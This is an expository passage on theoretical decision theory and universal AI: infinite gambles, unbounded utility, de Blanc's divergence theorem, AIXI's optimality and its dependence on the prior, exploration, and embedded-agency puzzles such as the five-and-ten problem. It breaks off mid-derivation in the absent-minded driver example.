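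On the doorstep, Lin learns that B has paid $16. She still values A, whose result is unknown, above any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever B had paid. By following her own preferences at each step, she has ended up with A minus $50, when she could have stayed at home with A.

Foresight doesn't protect Lin in a variant of the story. This time the stranger is coming to see her, and will tell her what A has paid before offering her B for $100. Lin knows that she would accept, because any result of A would be finite. She would then have B minus $100, which she now likes less than A minus $50. So she pays $50 to avoid the meeting and the free information it would give her, although she could have listened and kept A.

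Lin breaks what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any question whose possible answers can be listed, even if the list is endless. If someone would prefer B to A whichever answer they learned, the principle requires them to prefer B to A now. If Lin learned what either ticket paid, she would prefer the other ticket, whatever the amount, so the principle requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

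Savage's sure-thing principle, a central part of orthodox decision theory, is the same rule limited to finitely many answers. Its defenders argue that people who break it choose plans that are certain to turn out worse than another available plan, pay to avoid information, and ignore advice from better-informed friends who share their goals. Russell and Isaacs point out that all these arguments apply equally to infinite lists of answers. Someone who thinks Lin is rational therefore needs another reason to accept expected utility theory for finite gambles.

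### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee devised a series of bets that are each favourable to someone who values every dollar equally, but together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues present them as offers from a man called Ivan, who tosses a fair coin until it lands tails.

| Bet | Wins | Loses | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $1.50 |
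| 2 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $4 if it is on toss 1 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $10 if it is on toss 2 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $22 if it is on toss 3 | $0.0625 |

The series is infinite. Each possible loss is twice the one before plus $2, and each possible win is twice the one before plus $3. A bet is void if neither of its conditions occurs.

Suppose someone takes all the bets and the first tails comes on toss 3. Bet 3 wins $21, bet 4 loses $22, and the rest are void, so the total is −$1. Whichever toss gives the first tails, the bet with that number wins and the next one loses a dollar more. If tails never comes, bet 1 loses $1. The expected gains add up to $2, but the person is certain to lose $1.

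An agent that takes only the first ten bets has one chance in 1,024 of winning $3,069, the same chance of breaking even, and otherwise loses $1, so its expected gain is just under $2. Each further bet makes the win larger and less likely. If the agent takes all the bets, it can no longer win, because every win is cancelled by a larger loss.

### When every computable environment is possible

An agent may never meet anyone like Ivan. But Peter de Blanc proved that some agents can't avoid gambles of this kind, because their own beliefs contain them. The theorem in de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, rests on these assumptions:

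- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability.
- A computable function supplies a positive lower bound on each of those probabilities, given a program for the environment. For example, the bound for the i-th program on a list could be 2^(−i).
- Utility depends only on the agent's endless sequence of perceptions.
- Utility has no upper bound, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee more than any given amount of it. Every computable utility function without an upper bound meets this condition.

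The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is undefined for every policy.

The proof uses a function that grows too fast to compute. List all programs in order, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints before halting. For any computable function f and constant c, f(j) + c cannot exceed B(j) for every j. If it did, some program could look up its own position m in the list, compute f(m) + c and print it. B(m) would then be at least f(m) + c, which contradicts the assumption. Because this holds however large c is, B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

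Next, we turn each of these programs into an environment. The environment first reproduces everything the agent has observed so far. It then runs the program and shows the agent perceptions worth at least N, where N is the number the program prints.

The environment's probability is at least the computable lower bound. One divided by that bound is also computable, so B exceeds it infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility of at least one divided by their probability. Each contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

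Informally, a short program can print 10^100, and a slightly longer one can print a tower of exponents 10^100 levels high. The extra length reduces the probability by a modest factor, while the utility grows by a vastly larger one. Choosing a different policy doesn't help, because the agent's actions don't affect these environments. Evidence doesn't help either, since Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of environments that fit everything observed so far.

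An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), treats the simpler case of a single input to an unknown function. It concludes that, under such a prior, a computable utility function has finite expectations if and only if it is bounded. The idealised agent AIXI has finite expected utility when its rewards are bounded and its discount weights have a finite sum.

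### What the ways out cost

A bounded utility function is the simplest solution, since an average of numbers between two limits also lies between them. According to *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023), Savage's framework already forces utility to be bounded. Savage counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an option, and his states can be divided into an infinite sequence of events, each with positive probability. Without a bound, someone could construct a St. Petersburg gamble by assigning ever better outcomes to ever less likely events.

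Bounding the utility function changes how the agent ranks ordinary, finite options. Suppose the utility of N happy lives is N/(N + 1 billion), which never reaches 1. A trillion lives then have a utility of just over 0.999. An agent with this function would choose a trillion lives for certain over a 99.9% chance of any larger number, however large, with no lives otherwise. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) objects that such an agent can't value each additional happy life equally, regardless of how many there already are.

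Utility can remain unbounded if the lotteries are restricted. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow this when every lottery has only finitely many outcomes. A less drastic rule allows infinitely many outcomes as long as expected utility stays finite, but ordinary beliefs can break even that rule. Ord considers uncertainty about a constant risk that the future will end. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every annual risk between 0 and 1% seems equally likely. A risk of 1% gives an expected 100 years and a risk of 0.1% gives 1,000, but the average over all the possible risks is infinite. The rule would have to forbid this belief to any agent that values each year equally, whatever the agent's evidence.

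Using a smaller class of hypotheses would prevent de Blanc's theorem from applying, but the agent could never learn that it was in an environment it had excluded, however strong the evidence. Another proposal keeps all the environments and makes each less probable in proportion to the utility at stake in it. The expectations can then converge, because no computable function bounds the probabilities from below. But this makes the agent's beliefs depend on its goals, so two agents with the same evidence could disagree about the facts only because their goals differ.

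De Blanc considers two other kinds of utility function. In the first, utility depends on the world itself and not just on the agent's perceptions, which is more plausible for people who care about their families. The theorem would no longer apply, but expected utility might still not converge. In the second, utility is uncomputable. His example is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions. If the i-th program has a weight of 2^(−i), this length grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i for any computable policy, so its expected value is finite. But the agent then has no general way to calculate how good an outcome is, and few people would want an outcome just because it is hard to describe.

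The remaining option is to give up Dominance for infinite lotteries. One could limit it to lotteries that are not better than every one of their possible results, which would exclude the St. Petersburg gamble in a principled way. Ord's proposal also gives up Dominance for infinite lotteries. He uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … becomes an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … becomes 2ω. Taking the possible prizes in order of size, he values the St. Petersburg gamble at about log₂ω, and a 50% chance of it at half that.

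Ord argues that this undermines a common argument for bounded utility. It answers the complaint that all infinite expectations look alike. But the total still depends on the order of addition, since adding toss by toss gives ω, far more than log₂ω. Some other sums depend on an arbitrary choice made when constructing the numbers. The proposal also doesn't help Lin. Russell and Isaacs show that no outcome could be worth exactly as much as her ticket. The ticket is better than every finite sum, but it always pays a finite sum, so anything better than all finite sums is better than the ticket. If an outcome were worth log₂ω, getting it for certain would be better than the gamble that Ord values at log₂ω.

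Ignoring small probabilities is even worse, because it can violate Dominance for finite lotteries. In 1777 the Comte de Buffon proposed disregarding chances of 1 in 10,000 or less, which would make the St. Petersburg gamble worth 13. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so Buffon's rule would disregard every order, even though one of them must come up.

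### Whether a rational agent may have unbounded utilities

Arntzenius and colleagues call bans on unbounded utilities a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort. Their main example is Methuselah, whose preferences seem perfectly coherent. He says he would give up a guaranteed dollar for any nonzero chance of living longer, if the number of extra years were large enough. For a one-in-a-million chance, those years must have more than a million times the utility he now gets from a dollar. Smaller chances require still more, so his utility has no upper bound.

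They treat McGee's bets as they treat Satan's apple. Any finite number of the bets is better than none, all of them are worse than none, and there is no best set to take. To show that unbounded utilities aren't the cause, they divide the bets among infinitely many people. Bet 4, for example, becomes 22 bets, each risking $1 to win a little over $2. Each person's bet is favourable even if their utility is bounded, as long as it is linear over a few dollars, but the group is still certain to lose $1.

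This is a good reply to McGee, but it doesn't cover Lin. She isn't facing an endless series of offers, and her plan is worse than staying at home, an option that no other plan is certain to beat. Arntzenius and colleagues could still say that each of her choices was rational when she made it. But Russell and Isaacs point out that this reply would also excuse people who break Savage's finite principle.

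McGee himself gives one of the best-known arguments against a bound. If utility is bounded, he argues, a person should give up a thousand years of bliss for a Snickers bar today, provided the bliss would start far enough in the future. This assumes that the bar adds the same amount of utility whatever the person's future holds. A defender of bounds could deny that assumption, which Methuselah's case doesn't need.

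Russell and Isaacs identify a condition weaker than a bound, which they call Limitedness. It rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last relative to some baseline, but it still allows infinite value. In their example, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and she prefers any increase in her chance of the aquarium to any chance of the park. The aquarium is infinitely better than the park for her, but she can't keep doubling the value of her prospects, because no chance exceeds 1. Russell and Isaacs prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, Limitedness and the ordinary independence condition together are equivalent to the infinite version of independence that Lin violates.

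Methuselah's preferences still violate Limitedness, unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences reasonable and admit that they are "not sure what to think". Methuselah can rank his options by expected utility if every gamble he could face has a finite expected utility, but under de Blanc's assumptions none does.

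## Optimising across all computable environments

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount weights have a finite sum, De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply and every environment has a best policy. But the best policy differs between environments, and an agent usually doesn't know which one it is in, so it would help if a single policy were best in all of them.

### Why the agent needs a weighting

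Suppose someone is looking for a 1 at three points, A, B and C. Each point holds 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions from the points to the values. The table shows whether each of two searches finds a 1 within two looks.

| Values at A, B, C | Look at A, then B | Look at C, then B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | No | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | No | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |
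| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |

Both searches succeed for six of the eight functions. So does any other search, even one that chooses the second point after seeing the value at the first. Four of the functions have a 1 at the first point. Of the other four, two have a 1 at the second point, whichever point the search chooses.

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem for search. Averaged over all functions on a finite set, any two methods that never look at the same point twice perform equally well by any measure. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, on this average, a method that looks for low values by moving downhill does no better than one that moves uphill. He describes a similar result for learning from data.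 Over all possible worlds, a scientist who always picks the learning method that did worst on test data does as well as one who picks the method that did best.

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) objects that the functions aren't equally likely, since many would never arise in a real problem. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods tie if and only if any two functions that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. Making (0, 0, 0) in the table a hundred times more likely than the rest would therefore not favour any method. If (1, 0, 0) is more likely than (0, 0, 1), however, looking at A and then B is better than looking at C and then B.

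So the searcher has to know which arrangements are more likely. Wolpert doesn't believe that all functions are equally likely, and weights them equally only to prove results. But he also shows that the methods again perform equally well if we average over all possible weightings, so someone has to choose a particular weighting.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, use the universal prior. They assume that an unknown computer program produced the function being optimised, and treat that program as a random string of bits. Functions with short programs then get more weight, and some search methods do better than others. But they prove that, under weak assumptions, no computable method does much better than random search. Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind simply assume one prior. He is right, but the no-free-lunch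 theorem implies that every searcher needs some such assumption.

### The AIXI formula

AIXI extends the universal prior from search to agents that act. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the action it takes at step k in one line:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

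Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each program q is a possible environment, which takes in the agent's actions and produces observations and rewards. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing U is like choosing a programming language, and it determines how long each program is.
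- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the agent's past and a given possible future. A program that contradicts the past drops out, which is how AIXI learns.
- The square bracket is the total reward from now until step m.
- The alternating sums and maxima average over what the agent might perceive at each step and assume that it then takes the best action available. The "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest resulting value.

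AIXI explores when the information is expected to add more reward later than it gives up now, so the formula contains no separate rule for exploring. Suppose going left always gives a reward of 0.5. Programs with a quarter of the remaining weight predict that going right always gives 1, and the rest predict that it always gives 0. With one step left, going right has an expected reward of 0.25, so AIXI goes left. With ten steps left, always going left gives a total of 5. Trying right once, then staying with right if it gives 1 and returning to left if it gives 0, has an expected total of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.875. AIXI therefore tries right if it has more than three steps left.

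No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, but that is a separate problem from whether AIXI's policy is the best one.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI can't be best in every environment, as the earlier example of going left or right showed. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a version in which a wrong first action can't be undone. One first action leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and the other leads to hell, where every reward is 0. The two environments differ in which action leads where, so whatever an agent does first, it gets no reward in one of them.

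Hutter nevertheless wrote "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and looked for a weaker sense in which this could be true. The simplest such sense is that AIXI maximises expected reward under its prior, which is true by construction. Similarly, a gambler who starts with equal weights on every possible payout rate of a slot machine can calculate the best way to play under those weights.

Another sense is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI has this property. Every environment has positive weight, so a policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher weighted average. No such policy exists, because AIXI maximises that average.

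The same argument limits how much a rival can gain. If a rival earns 0.0005 less than AIXI in one environment and more in only one other, which has 1/1,024 of the weight, it can gain at most 0.512 there. Hutter calls this property balanced Pareto optimality.

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. Hutter proves that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the policy that maximises expected reward under a prior over that class. Self-optimising policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. No policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments, because it includes the heaven and hell pair.

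By 2009, Hutter thought the main problem had shifted from proving that AIXI is optimal to finding a definition of optimality that is "sufficiently strong but still satisfiable".

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter showed that Pareto optimality is far too weak a criterion, because every policy, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments.

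Their proof uses "buddy environments", which reward a given policy and punish its rivals. Suppose a rival does at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can reach. We can build an environment that replays this history and then makes every later reward 1 if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise.

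π scores higher than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. If the discount weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the two first disagree at step 3, π scores 8.1 more out of a possible 10. The environment is computable even if π is not, because the environment's program only has to store a finite history and one action.

Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal still holds, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Pareto optimality does not weight environments, so it cannot separate policies, for much the same reason that search methods perform equally well on average in the no-free-lunch theorem. For every environment that favours one policy over another, there is a different environment that favours the other.

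### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

The remaining claim is that AIXI maximises expected reward under a universal prior. But there are infinitely many universal priors, because there are infinitely many universal machines. The choice matters little for predicting a sequence, because switching between machines adds only a few errors if one can imitate the other using a short extra program. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

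The "indifference prior" applies to an agent with a finite life of m steps and, in the simplest case, two actions, left and right. It is defined using a new machine that reads the first m bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the new machine swaps left and right before passing the action to the original machine. All keys have equal weight, so for every program in which going left is good, there is an equally weighted one in which going right is equally good. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI may follow any of them.

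The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy π. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture and add one environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows π. After the agent first departs from π, this environment always gives a reward of 0.

Suppose the added environment has weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture has weight ε/2, where ε = 0.01 and values range from 0 to 1. As shares of the total, these weights are 1/1.01, or about 99%, and 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. Departing from π earns nothing in the added environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most about 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps following π as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so.

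Experience doesn't correct this. While the agent follows π, the added environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence shifts weight from one to the other. Although AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, it may never learn what other actions would lead to.

Suppose AIXI earns 1 for every bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow π and score one third, whereas tossing a coin would score one half. An agent that cares only about the next reward would deviate from π whenever it expects π's next guess to be wrong, because following π would then earn it nothing.

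Any Bayesian with absurd beliefs will act absurdly, and this does not seem to be an objection to maximising expected reward. Once someone has fixed the machine and the discounting, AIXI's objective is well defined and a best policy exists. But Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without parameters, and in 2009 he still expected it to be essentially independent of the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter later showed that it depends on that choice, and concluded that AIXI is a relative theory.

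### What this means for measuring intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence, which they understood as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν × V_ν(π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, w_ν is the weight of ν under a universal prior, and V_ν(π) is the value of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is therefore the expected reward of π under the prior, and AIXI has the highest score by definition if it uses the same prior.

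AIXI can score near the bottom if policies are scored with a different prior from its own. If 99% of the weight is on an environment that gives minimum reward forever after AIXI's first action and maximum reward forever after any other, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The dogmatic prior can also bring any computable policy's score as close to the maximum as we like, and Leike and Hutter note that "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy on a suitable machine.

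### Looking for a natural machine

One reply is that these machines are contrived. The machine behind the indifference prior, for instance, has no programs of m bits or fewer, so for an agent that lives a million steps, every environment would take at least a million bits to describe. If we could identify the natural universal machines, we could ignore the rest. Hutter called identifying them the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

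In 2010, Markus Müller tried to give more weight to machines that other machines can imitate with short programs. This required a set of weights that stays the same when the weighting procedure is repeated, and no such set exists.

Another idea is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that can imitate it with few extra bits. The dogmatic machine passes this test, since with ε = 0.01 it needs only seven extra bits to imitate the original. We could also require the reference machine to imitate each accepted machine with few extra bits, which would exclude dogmas that take a long program to describe. But "do nothing" has a very short program, so that dogma would probably still pass. As Leike and Hutter point out, the test also requires someone to choose the reference machine.

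### Adding exploration

Another reply is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. If an agent with a dogmatic prior broke the rule even once, it could find out that hell does not follow.

Asymptotic optimality is a different standard, which doesn't depend on the prior. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, the gap between the value it can still expect and the best value still available shrinks to zero over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero, which allows occasional lapses. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments.

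*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), also by Lattimore and Hutter, covers deterministic computable environments. It proves that some policies meet the weak standard under constant discounting, that none of these policies is computable, and that no policy meets the strong standard under any "reasonable" discount function. If a deterministic agent keeps testing an inferior action for ever, it keeps losing value in an environment where that action never improves. If it stops testing, it misses the improvement in another environment where the action gets better just after the last test.

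An agent that explores at random can avoid the dilemma, because its chance of exploring at any one step can shrink toward zero while the number of tests still grows without limit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose chance of exploring rises with how much it expects to learn about which environment it is in. This agent meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead.

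*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that an agent can become nearly optimal without a model of its environment. The agent predicts the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that it eventually stays within any chosen ε of the optimal value, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about the returns its own behaviour will bring, a condition known as a grain of truth. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem allows at most one random choice per thousand steps. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee an ε below 1/4.

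The weakness of the asymptotic standard is that it does not penalise permanent mistakes. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), an agent that meets the strong standard will eventually act optimally "from its position". An agent in hell meets the standard easily, because no action can earn it more than 0.

Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which leads to a permanent trap, and it chooses between them at random once in every thousand steps. Its chance of falling into the trap is 1 in 2,000 at each step, and 99.3% by step 10,000. Leike and Hutter similarly complain that BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that meets the weak standard, sometimes has to explore even when it assigns a very high probability to an extremely bad result.

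Exploration is a good remedy where the agent can recover from its mistakes, as in ergodic Markov decision processes. In other environments, an agent that refuses to test a dangerous action reasons like the dogmatic AIXI. Whether its caution is sensible depends on how likely the danger is, so the problem of choosing a prior remains.

### AIXI as an upper bound

Recent papers differ in how much they claim for AIXI. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) repeats the older description of it as Pareto-optimal and self-optimising. Given Leike and Hutter's results, Pareto optimality means very little for the class of all computable environments, and no policy can be self-optimising there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists both properties, but adds that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally. It mentions Thompson sampling as one remedy, in which an agent picks an environment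 at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Kim and Lee call AIXI optimal with respect to its prior, and describe it as self-optimising only where a self-optimising policy exists.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also qualify AIXI's optimality in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg. They say that AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. They then use AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence, as measured by the Legg–Hutter score.

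This limit applies only to an average over all computable environments. In any one environment, including ours, an agent designed for it could earn more reward than AIXI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this average may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in our world. They also note that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, though people often treat it as irrelevant because any universal machine can imitate any other with a program of fixed size. The dogmatic prior shows how much this choice can matter. For any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI follow that policy unless the expected reward is very low.

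One suggested remedy is to train an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from sources of interest, so that the prior's weights depend partly on that data and not just on the choice of universal Turing machine. Such data could correct a dogmatic prior only if some of it came from agents that had deviated from the policy the prior favours.

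## Agents that are part of the world they optimise

AIXI is separate from its environment, so each possible action has a well-defined outcome. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such agents to Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to images on a screen, so some sequence of presses is best, even if Alexei never finds it.

"Embedded Agency" describes an agent called Emmy, who is physically part of the world she is trying to improve. She can't hold a complete model of that world, because she is smaller than it and the model would have to include a complete model of herself. Her choice is also a fact about the world. She will take only one action, so to compare it with the others she has to work out what would happen if she did something she is not going to do.

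An agent that knows its own source code may be able to predict its choice before making it. If it is certain that it won't take some action, the probability of any result given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. Agents that reason by proof don't divide by zero, but they can confidently choose the wrong option.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program with access to its own source code and the world's. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. The world pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

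Such a proof exists. In standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "if I take the $10 I get 0" is true of any agent that doesn't take the $10. The argument also needs Löb's theorem, published in 1955. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof can also prove the statement itself. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

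1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. An agent that searches for long enough will find a proof of the right form, so it takes the $5.
3. It then gets 5, as S states. It doesn't take the $10, so the part of S about the $10 is also true.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's formal system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
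6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent has proved only true statements. It takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing, a statement that is true only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would bring.

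*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) considers an agent that keeps the first payoff it can prove for each action, then takes the action with the higher payoff. Step 2 works for this agent only if it knows that its search would find a proof of "the $10 pays 0" before a proof of "the $10 pays 10". An agent that tries short proofs first would take the $10 here, because the ordinary proof that it pays 10 is very short. But in a world that is harder to predict, the ordinary proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does.

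A spurious proof can also come from someone else. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside and acts on them if they are valid, so a malicious helper can mislead it with a valid proof.

### Proposed repairs

The programmer Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule known as playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it takes that action immediately. A sound formal system proves only true statements, so it can't contain such a proof, because the agent would then take the action and make the statement false. This eliminates the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays 0. The agent can prove that taking the $10 pays 10, so if it could also prove that taking it pays 0, it could prove that it won't take the $10.

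An earlier agent, in Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), gets a similar effect by looking for proofs up to a fixed length and acting on the highest payoff it has proved for any action. If it could easily prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 pays a million, and would therefore take it. Benson-Tilsen shows that something like this is unavoidable for simple agents that can find out whether any given statement is provable, because the only search order that guarantees the best action is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action.

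These repairs work by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing and doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the chicken rule. The rule is also harder to apply to agents that use probabilities. A commenter on Slepnev's essay describes a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An agent might be 99% sure that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and that if it takes action 2 it will get 5. It then takes action 2. Both "if" statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1, so checking its beliefs against the facts would not reveal the mistake.

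Another idea is to compare statements of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff" and trust the one with the shorter proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that can take 5 for certain, or choose a risky action that yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the risky action only if it can prove that the action yields 10. Arithmetic is consistent, as far as anyone knows, so the action would yield 10. Yet it can also be proved that if the agent takes the action, it gets 0. Taking the action would mean the agent had proved that it yields 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so arithmetic would be inconsistent and the payoff would be 0.

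Perhaps a real agent could never be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. It would then never have to divide zero by zero, but its predictions can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would only do so if it were insane, and so it keeps going left whatever is on the right.

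The agent could instead take every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. These experiments would teach the agent that $10 is more than $5. But an action can have different results when the agent takes it regularly than when it takes it as a rare experiment. Suppose an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a tiny random chance of theft, so stealing looks profitable in the experiments, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole regularly.

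*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent should consider, for each action, a copy of itself hard-wired to take that action, and choose the action whose copy does best. The copy that takes the $10 gets $10, so this solves the problem. However, the method changes only one copy of the agent and treats the behaviour of any others, such as a predictor's simulation, as fixed, just as causal decision theory does. Agents that reason by proof were meant to recognise those other copies.

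### Worlds that depend on the agent's source code

Even if an agent could tell what each of its options leads to, it could not do best in every world if outcomes can depend on its source code. For any program A, we can define a world where an agent whose code is identical to A scores 0 and every other agent scores 1. In that world, a program that differs from A only in an unused line scores higher than A.

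The usual reply is that such a world is unfair, because payoffs in it depend on what an agent is rather than what it does. On this view, we should count only worlds in which any two agents with the same output get the same payoff. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, because the predictor considers only which boxes the agent takes.

But this restriction isn't enough. A writer on the forum LessWrong, drnickbone, described a way to construct a fair problem that defeats any given decision theory, T. In a simple version, a world has two doors and runs a copy of T to compute which door T would open in that world. It then puts $5 behind that door and $10 behind the other. Everyone who opens the same door gets the same amount, so the world is fair. T gets $5, while a trivial program that always opens the other door gets $10. If T chooses at random, the world can put the $10 behind the door that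 T is less likely to open, so T finds it at most half the time.

We could also exclude worlds that simulate a particular decision theory, but a world might contain an equivalent calculation in a form that nobody would recognise. A more promising approach is to weaken the requirement that the agent must meet. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* concerns an agent that chooses by searching for proofs, in worlds that are provably fair. The agent does at least as well as any rival of the same general kind, if its formal system can prove what the rival does and what the rival gets. With an extra axiom that locates the $10, T would open the right door, but it would then be a different program from the one inside the world.

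That result doesn't extend to worlds that react to what can be proved about the agent. Suppose one world gives a reward only if there is a proof that the agent goes left, and another only if there is a proof that it goes right. An agent can easily earn the reward in either world alone, but no agent that chooses by searching for proofs about its world earns it in both. If the agent's formal system were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and the agent would act the same way in both worlds. A proof in that system that the agent acts differently in the two worlds would therefore prove the system's own consistency, which a consistent system can't do.

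Each of the fair worlds still has a best output, but no agent produces it in all of them. In the last section, agents fell short because they didn't know which environment they were in. Here they fall short even with the world's complete source code.

### The absent-minded driver

An embedded agent may also have to make the same decision at several places in the world without knowing which one it is at. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published an example in 1997. A driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. He therefore has to use the same probability of continuing, p, at both. In advance, his expected payoff is

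4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

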